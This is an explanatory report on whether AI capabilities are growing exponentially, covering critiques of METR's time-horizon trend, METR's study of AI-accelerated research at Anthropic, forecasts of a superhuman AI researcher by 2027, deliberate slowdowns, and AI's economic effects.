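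A separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that METR's doubling times are more reliable than its horizons. It examined the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact even though it discards failed attempts and often has only a few successful ones. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful attempts alone suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

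The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by 2.3 raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart but doesn't change its slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. ErnestScribbler notes that the slope could be biased because METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks. The times recorded for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. METR hasn't published the data needed to check this.

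### S-curves on tests scored out of 100

Claims that progress is levelling off often rest on tests with a maximum score. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises Ethan Mollick, a management professor, for seeing exponential growth in four such tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose from about 12% to about 94%, most of the available range. Mollick's curve for GDPval, which compares AI with human experts on professional work, doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% in April 2026.

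Splained is right that these scores can't keep growing exponentially and that an S-curve fits some of them better. But this doesn't support the post's other conclusion, that AI improvement is slowing. A score of 12% means odds of about 0.14 to 1 that a given answer is right, and 94% means odds of about 16 to 1, which is about 115 times higher. If the odds grow at a constant exponential rate, the percentage follows a logistic S-curve exactly, and the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line.

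The same test answers can produce an exponential, an S-curve or a straight line, depending on how progress is measured. METR's formula relates ability to the logarithm of the odds of success, so a steady rise in ability produces an S-curve in scores on any fixed test.

Splained's other objection, that higher scores may come from more computation on each question, holds on any scale. On the logic-puzzle benchmark Pencil Puzzle Bench, the leading model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt in its top-scoring setting, while the lower-scoring GPT-5.1 cost $0.28 in a more modest one. METR's horizons could likewise grow partly because agents run for longer. The agents would still be completing longer tasks, but those tasks would be more expensive, as Ord has also warned.

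### An S-curve in METR's minutes

Time horizons have no maximum, so if they levelled off, the test itself wouldn't be the obvious explanation. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that they might be about to. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve to them:

horizon = *γ* × σ(*δ*₁ × date + *δ*₂)

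The function σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *γ* is the ceiling. The estimated inflection point, where the curve is steepest and begins to level off, is 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and reported an inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so its errors are ratios. Suppose a curve gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of five minutes instead of 30 seconds, and GPT-5 147 minutes instead of 137. The GPT-5 error is larger in minutes (10 against 4.5), but the GPT-3.5 error is larger as a ratio (a factor of 10 against about 1.07).

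| Model | Measured | Curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 147 minutes | 100 | 0.01 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the small error on GPT-5 counts five times as much as the tenfold error on GPT-3.5, but when they are measured in doublings, only the GPT-3.5 error matters. A curve fitted in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models, and it could put GPT-4 at one second instead of four minutes and still fit almost as well. A curve fitted in logarithms gives a tenfold error the same weight in any year.

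Either choice can be valid, depending on the question. Someone forecasting next year's horizon in hours may care most about the latest models. But the question here was whether growth has been exponential since 2019, and a method that almost ignores the first four years can't answer that well.

The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's fit minimised a different kind of error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable for this reason. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two, which makes it easier for the S-curve to match the data.

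The ceiling gives a better test, because later models can exceed it. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons on METR's original suite of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The curve should therefore have stood at about 1 hour 43 minutes at the inflection in early June, which puts its ceiling near 3 hours 25 minutes.

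Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had already passed that ceiling. Its horizon on the same suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, about 40% higher. But a single result is weak evidence when the estimates are so noisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an upper limit of over 20 hours for this estimate. METR attributed that high limit to a shortage of test data.

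Later models have much longer horizons, but we can't compare them directly with the old ceiling because METR's January suite gives longer estimates. It puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes instead of 137. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives about five and a half hours. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is about twice that, although its interval starts at 5 hours. Mythos's estimate of 16 hours or more is about three times the adjusted ceiling, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

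The doubling times support the same conclusion. On an S-curve, the proportional growth rate at the inflection is half what it was at the start. If the inflection had come by June 2025, the doubling time should have been twice its original length by then and kept rising. METR instead found that it fell from seven months to about four.

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for a plateau. In their second model, a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base language model and one for reasoning. They prove that the product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly between the first and last inflection points, and finally levels off. If this model is right, METR's straight line would continue only if researchers kept finding new methods, which is not guaranteed.

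This second model fits METR's time horizons in minutes worse than the simple S-curve does, with a mean squared error of 204. It puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Later evidence doesn't favour those dates. OpenAI's loss figures, which measure base models, improved steeply in 2026, and METR still reported rapid doubling in November. Neither result conflicts with the broader idea that progress comes from one method after another, and companies did switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning and then back to pretraining.

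The preprint called continued exponential growth plausible and claimed only to offer an alternative. A later version, published as a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is more assertive. Its title is *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although its abstract still says the aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

### How long should a trend last?

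In May 2026 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten listed three cases in which forecasters had expected a trend to level off too soon: the Wharton group's paper, United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, and official forecasts of solar power. In the last two, forecasters predicted year after year that the trend was about to flatten, but it continued. He added that the first AI model released after the paper was far from the curve the paper had predicted.

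Alexander agrees that every exponential ends eventually. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had a good enough reason to pay for the next one. He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. For people who don't trust any such explanation, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has.

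The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it is *T* years old, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is:

*t*/(*T* + *t*)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%, as he says. It has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years, which is the median. The average is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long durations.

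The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends on when the trend began.

| Trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress since 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The "scaling era" since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster doubling since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander writes that the right number to use is the time since the trend last changed shape. METR's doubling time changed around 2024, so his wording strongly supports using the last row, which gives an even chance of another change within two years. The rule doesn't predict whether progress would speed up or slow down. A fall in the doubling time from four months to two would also end the current trend.

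The rule's assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People began to write about METR's chart because the line had become so steep, and interest in a trend may peak at a particular stage. We also know something about what drives this trend. Training budgets can't keep tripling for another decade, and the compute slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled begins around 2028. The rule is mainly useful for answering people who announce a plateau without giving a reason for its date. Events since May have barely tested it, because the formula gave the trend a 93% chance of surviving its next six months.

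### Shorter tasks inside AI companies

Naam accepts that METR's horizons have grown exponentially but denies that they describe real work. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
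| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From the companies' figures, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates from the ECI, using the rule of five points per doubling, are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

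Those longer estimates are themselves extrapolations. The highest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Mythos. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, so the gap is large even without the extrapolation.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, the forecasts would be delayed by about 20 months, because 33 is about five doublings and each takes four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, METR's doubling time doesn't apply to this kind of work.

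OpenAI's percentages are mixed evidence on whether progress is linear, exponential or levelling off. We can draw the type of curve METR uses through the two percentages for each month, placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

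The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, while the 80% horizon barely grew. The agents improved most on long tasks, so their success came to depend less on a task's length. This helped people a lot if they could check the work and discard the failures, but did little for those who needed reliable results without checking. The 80% figures are less well supported because they extrapolate to tasks of about 15 minutes from data on tasks of two hours or more.

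Several differences between METR's tests and company work could explain the gap in task length. METR times skilled programmers who are often new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's staff estimated times for a specialist, that alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold.

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences, including that the tasks involve no other agents, few limits on resources and little punishment for a single mistake. He also argues that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Tidy tasks could make the horizons too long in every year without changing how fast they grow, but they would distort the growth rate if agents were improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

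A single time horizon averaged over all of a company's research also hides large differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, used Naam's comparison to answer a critic who had cited the exponential growth of METR's horizons and the ECI as a reason to expect very advanced AI soon. The comparison supports caution about what agents can do now, but it is weaker evidence about how fast they are improving, because staff choose which tasks to give them. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Success rates would rise more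 slowly than the agents' abilities if researchers moved on to harder tasks, and faster if they learned which tasks suit an agent. OpenAI could separate these effects by running each new model on the same set of old tasks.

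## Whether AI systems doing AI research speed progress up

OpenAI's staff gave those tasks to agents while building the company's next models. If the agents help, they can start a feedback loop in which better AI adds research effort, that effort finds better algorithms, and those algorithms make better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), although some reserve the term for a system that develops its successor without human involvement.

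When AI systems do AI research, each improvement to them adds research effort but also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress speeds up only if the first effect is larger.

### The threshold

The standard model comes from the economics of research. It is the equation that Whitfill's group used to study a compute slowdown, with total research effort, *R*, in place of experimental compute:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

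As before, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and the constant *c* sets the overall speed. Doubling research effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. If β is 1, a team of the same size makes half the percentage gain each year once efficiency has doubled, because ideas have become scarcer.

If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles along with *A*. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the scarcer ideas divide it by 2^β. Growth therefore slows if λ/β is below 1, stays exponential if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

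The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes if β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| All five | 135 | 60 | 34 |

In the last column, the equation fits infinitely many doublings into the first 41 months. No real process can do that, so the equation must stop applying at some point, for instance when chips or electricity run short.

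A loop below the threshold can still cause a burst of progress. Suppose λ is 0.5 and full automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 100. The growth rate jumps tenfold, so efficiency first doubles in 1.2 months instead of 12. Each later doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. The pace returns to its old level about 26 months after automation, when efficiency has risen a hundredfold. At one doubling a year, the same rise would have taken more than six and a half years.

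Whitfill's group used a λ/β estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, just below the threshold. With β at 1, each doubling would take 3.5% longer than the last, which is hard to tell from steady exponential growth. If the true value were 1.05, each doubling would take 3.4% less time than the last, so a small error in the estimate can change whether doublings slow down or speed up. The estimate is for returns to experimental compute, and returns to AI labour could differ. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed the question for METR in July 2026, in a commentary on a new paper that models whether feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

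### What can weaken the loop

Experiments need compute as well as researchers. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute. If the number of AI researchers grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, effort grows only tenfold. Doubling *A* then raises effort by 41%, and λ/β must exceed 2 before growth accelerates.

Better algorithms partly offset this by reducing the compute that experiments need. A test that needed 1,000 chips might need 500. This helps less when researchers want to know whether a method works at the largest scale, since that scale keeps rising. AI could also get more out of a fixed number of experiments by choosing better ones, a skill researchers call research taste.

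Some work still needs human judgement, and this limits the speed-up even when AI is extremely fast at everything else. If AI does 80% of a project's work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. That limit rises to ten times at 90% automation and a hundred times at 99%, so most of the speed-up could come from automating the last few tasks.

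The difficulty of finding improvements may also grow faster than it did before, which would raise β. The chip industry offset the growing difficulty for decades by hiring more researchers. AI companies could offset it by running more copies of their models, but only if those copies can do the kind of research that still produces results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether the feedback loop has started comes from a METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi quotes METR's list of the evidence it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

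METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

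Luisa Rodriguez says in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure of about two.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but its growth rate hadn't risen enough to explain the change, so the extra progress must have come from somewhere else. Whitfill's group inferred that effective compute had been growing about 14-fold a year, with a factor of 4 from training compute and 3.5 from algorithms. If Anthropic's past was similar and capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace would require effective compute to grow 14 × 14, or 196-fold, a year. With training compute still growing fourfold, algorithms would have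 to improve roughly 49-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, which is about three times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

METR had a similar reason to find a large acceleration surprising. Given diminishing returns and the reliance on compute, such an acceleration would probably have required remarkable growth in other inputs, according to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling anyway, though they still disagreed among themselves.

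### How much of it is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though this share is very uncertain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. This matches taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4.

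Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But staff described early signs of such contributions. According to Rodriguez, one employee told METR that the company had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

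AI that helps researchers test ideas fits the feedback model only in part. A researcher who tests ten ideas instead of one gets more done, but the number of useful ideas still depends on the researcher and the available chips. The feedback loop becomes much stronger if the AI can also come up with the ideas and judge the results.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. By Anthropic's count, Claude led almost none of the company's research work early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, still under human supervision. OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at delegated tasks, which differs from the share of research they lead because an agent can complete many of its tasks while people still decide what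 to investigate. Neither measure shows how much faster the company progresses. Claude's share of the work could rise without speeding up research if people had to spend as long checking that work as they would have spent doing it.

The speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. This timing is some evidence that AI systems doing AI research helped cause the speed-up, but METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. The fact that the faster pace lasted is stronger evidence. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough could have started it, but METR doubts that either could explain a whole year of faster progress.

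### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages. It acknowledges that readers of the public version must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said the redactions were needed to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

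METR is a non-profit funded by donations. It doesn't take payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to models. During the same period, it also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration". This criticism makes it less likely that METR was simply repeating the company's account.

That report mattered because Anthropic had planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated version of this threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said publicly in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. The statement was therefore correct, but by a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

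Anthropic's later estimates were lower. Zvi writes that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's 1.9 was higher partly because it included newer models that the public couldn't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. All of these estimates lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so they don't contradict each other, but they show why a rule that depends on reaching exactly 2 is hard to apply. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's latest filing for its stock-market listing says the company has crossed its threshold, a judgement based partly on what it expects from its next models.

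### Why the estimates run from 1.4 to 12

Several other estimates of AI's effect on research appeared in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from the spring, estimated how much faster engineers worked with AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, based an estimate on the amount of code Anthropic produced. Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity in informal Slack polls.

| What the estimate describes | Who made it | Speed-up |
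|---|---|---|
| Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, spring 2026 | *My picture of the present in AI* | about 1.6 |
| Total output of an Anthropic researcher, second quarter of 2026 | Kwa | more than 2 |
| Own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | Anthropic staff | about 12 |
| Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | METR | 1.9 |
| The same scores, allowing for one unusually large model | Toby Ord | 1.4 |
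| Overall progress, counting only the part due to AI | Lifland and colleagues | 1.7 |

The 12 and the 1.9 can both be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go about twice as fast. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them quickly. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed questions, and cited METR's own research on how badly people estimate such effects.

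Kwa starts from the amount of code merged at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Code is only one part of research, so output must have grown by less than a factor of eight. In one simple economic model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times the code gives twice the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa argues that every standard model he tried gives more than 2. These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as before, but an AI model may write longer code than a person would for the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

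Doubling each researcher's productivity wouldn't necessarily make the company's models improve twice as fast, because part of the progress comes from growing compute, which more productive researchers don't directly increase. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

METR and Ord disagree more directly, because both describe the same test scores. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that a larger run usually brings a one-time jump. If the scores are adjusted for that jump, progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the earlier calculation, that speed-up would still require algorithms to improve about tenfold a year instead of 3.5-fold.

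Todd had raised the same possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* when Mythos appeared. The model seemed to cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. He also thought Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI, or that AI might be learning general skills for working as an agent. At the time, he doubted that faster AI-assisted research was the explanation.

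Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against its rivals' models than against its own past, which gives some support to the catching-up explanation. METR accepts that Anthropic may have been catching up, but suggests that Anthropic's models may also have been less tuned to the tests. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration and attributed it to reasoning models, so automated research is not the only possible cause.

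Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR likewise says that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may be true, but outsiders can't judge how much that evidence should count against Ord's objection. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

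The index could also mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But the index may understate progress in mathematics, where scores haven't started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

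### Whether the loop has passed the threshold

A doubled pace doesn't show that λ/β is above 1. AI can speed up research while the loop is too weak to sustain itself, as in the example of the sudden burst. Anthropic also keeps adding chips, which lets it run more AI agents, so the pace could keep rising even if each improvement in algorithms added too little research effort to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

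METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute over the next 12 months, which counts against the feedback loop slowing down soon. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic removed that analysis from the public report. METR had warned in May that research could speed up substantially before AI automated it completely, so the absence of full automation isn't good evidence that the loop is weak.

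To find out which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, researchers would have to separate the effort due to better algorithms from the effort due to more chips, then check whether the growth of *A* kept rising when only the effort due to better algorithms increased. This would take more than a single comparison between two periods.

### The forecasts for 2027

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before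 2028.

They reached their dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |
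| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but several of the methods use the same data. The mid-2028 date depends on the kind of self-reports that METR considers weak. The automation figures rest on the assumption that the remaining tasks won't be much harder to automate than the earlier ones, yet companies tend to automate the easiest work first. If the hardest tenth of the work took a long time, people would still limit the overall pace.

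The earliest date comes from the group's full model, the only method in the table that fully models the feedback. It simulates many possible histories with different parameters. In the group's previous forecast, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The new forecast discards the histories that didn't reach that speed and relies on the few that did. This is reasonable if the model is right and only its parameters were too pessimistic. If the equations are wrong, the surviving histories may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons, and their predictions for 2027 would be unreliable. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required the histories to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

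Tom Davidson's simpler model predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the loop. This assumes that the threshold has been passed, so the model can't be evidence that it has.

METR's report surprised other forecasters too. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said he had been seriously wrong. He now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely than he did before the report. Todd, who had doubted in the spring that the loop explained Mythos, later extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

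### Slowing the loop on purpose

These forecasts don't account for a deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic has begun a small one. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Some came from the teams that train models, so the slowdown reduces research effort as well as delaying the next model.

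A second measure targets the feedback itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day restriction after training each model that advances AI capability. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

A fixed wait after each generation slows progress proportionally more as the generations get shorter. Suppose each generation doubles algorithmic efficiency and the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, as in the accelerating case. A three-month wait after each one lengthens the first cycle by a quarter and doubles the fifth. Later cycles would keep getting shorter but could never fall below three months, so efficiency would grow at most 16-fold a year instead of accelerating without limit.

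## How gains in capability reach the economy

Faster research gives companies better models sooner, but a better model adds little to the economy until it changes how people work. Altman claims that each step in capability multiplies economic value by more than the one before. Whether this holds depends largely on the role AI plays. It can speed up a person who stays in charge of the job, or it can take over part of the job completely, which changes how output grows.

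### AI as an assistant

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the economist Ali Merali measured how much a better AI assistant helps with professional tasks. He gave the tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants had to earn over $40,000 a year, have at least a year's experience and pass a screening survey that about 90% of applicants failed. Merali randomly assigned them to use one of 13 language models or to join a control group that worked without AI.

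The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. They included correcting a junior analyst's report, analysing an experiment and evaluating contracts. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if experienced peers rated the work at least 5 out of 7, so they had reason to work quickly and well.

Among the people who had AI, using a model trained with ten times the compute cut the time taken by 6.3%. Three more tenfold increases would cut it by about 18% (0.937³ ≈ 0.82), so a 26-minute task would take 21 minutes. Each tenfold increase makes a worker about 1.07 times as fast, so doubling a worker's speed through compute alone would take more than ten of them.

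A 1.07-fold gain is far smaller than the tenfold rise in spending, but larger models can still be worth building because one training run serves many workers. If 100 million people earning $50,000 a year used the model for all their work, saving 6.3% of their time would be worth about $315 billion a year, enough to repay a $10 billion training run in under two weeks. Repaying the next two steps would take about four months at $100 billion and three years at $1 trillion. A $10 trillion run would take more than thirty years.

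The 6.3% estimate is weak, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a cut of about 16% to an increase of about 6%. Merali has firmer statistical evidence for progress over time, with each year of newer models cutting task time by about 8%. This improvement is exponential but not super-exponential, and would halve task time in about eight years.

Part of the 8% trend may reflect the difference between having AI and not having it, because the calculation includes the control group and treats it as if it had used a model from November 2022. Merali attributes 56% of the annual gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but this split is uncertain because both estimates are uncertain.

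The participants used plain chatbots with limited access to tools. Annual improvement was 10.7% on analytical tasks but 4.8%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that needed several steps in other software. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about today's agents, which can operate the software themselves.

On the analytical tasks, Merali also had the models do the work alone.

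| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Person with a weaker model | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| Person with one of the strongest models | about 4.3 |

On these tasks, people improved weak models' drafts but made the best models' drafts worse. Ten times the compute raised the grade of a model's own work by half a point but didn't change the grade of work people did with the model's help. People may add more in real jobs, because they often know things that aren't in the instructions.

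### From task time to GDP

Economists have turned such results into forecasts by multiplying the gain on each task by that task's share of the economy. Daron Acemoglu did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Merali repeated the calculation with new numbers.

| Factor | Acemoglu, 2024 | Merali, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | about 23% | 100% |
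| Average gain on each task | 27% | 175% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| Total gain over ten years | about 0.7% | about 20% |

Acemoglu's total is less than 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 points. Acemoglu's 27% figure came from early studies of call centres and writing tasks, before companies had useful coding agents, so his estimate is best read as a forecast from 2024.

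Merali's 175% figure starts from an 81% rise in earnings per minute among people with AI, then adds five years of 8% improvements. The 81% is relative to a statistical baseline of $0.69 a minute. The rise is about 50% relative to the control group's actual average of $0.98. Average time fell by only 6%, which could be due to chance.

The gap arises because a few very fast workers can dominate average earnings per minute. Two people who each take 25 minutes to do a $15 task earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, the average time is the same, but average earnings per minute rise to $1.67. Starting from 50% instead of 81% lowers the ten-year forecast from 20% to about 14%, and starting from the change in average time lowers it to 7%.

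The multiplication is also doubtful for changes this large. The exposed work makes up about 11% of costs (19.9% × 57%). If that work became free and the economy used the freed resources to produce proportionally more of everything, output would rise by 13%. A gain of 20% requires people to buy much more of whatever AI makes cheap.

### AI as a substitute

Suppose AI does a share *s* of the necessary work instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. A project that took 100 hours then takes 100 × (1 − *s*) hours. If the freed workers move to the remaining work, and every unit of output still needs the same mix of work, output rises to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its earlier level, and the same limit applies to AI research.

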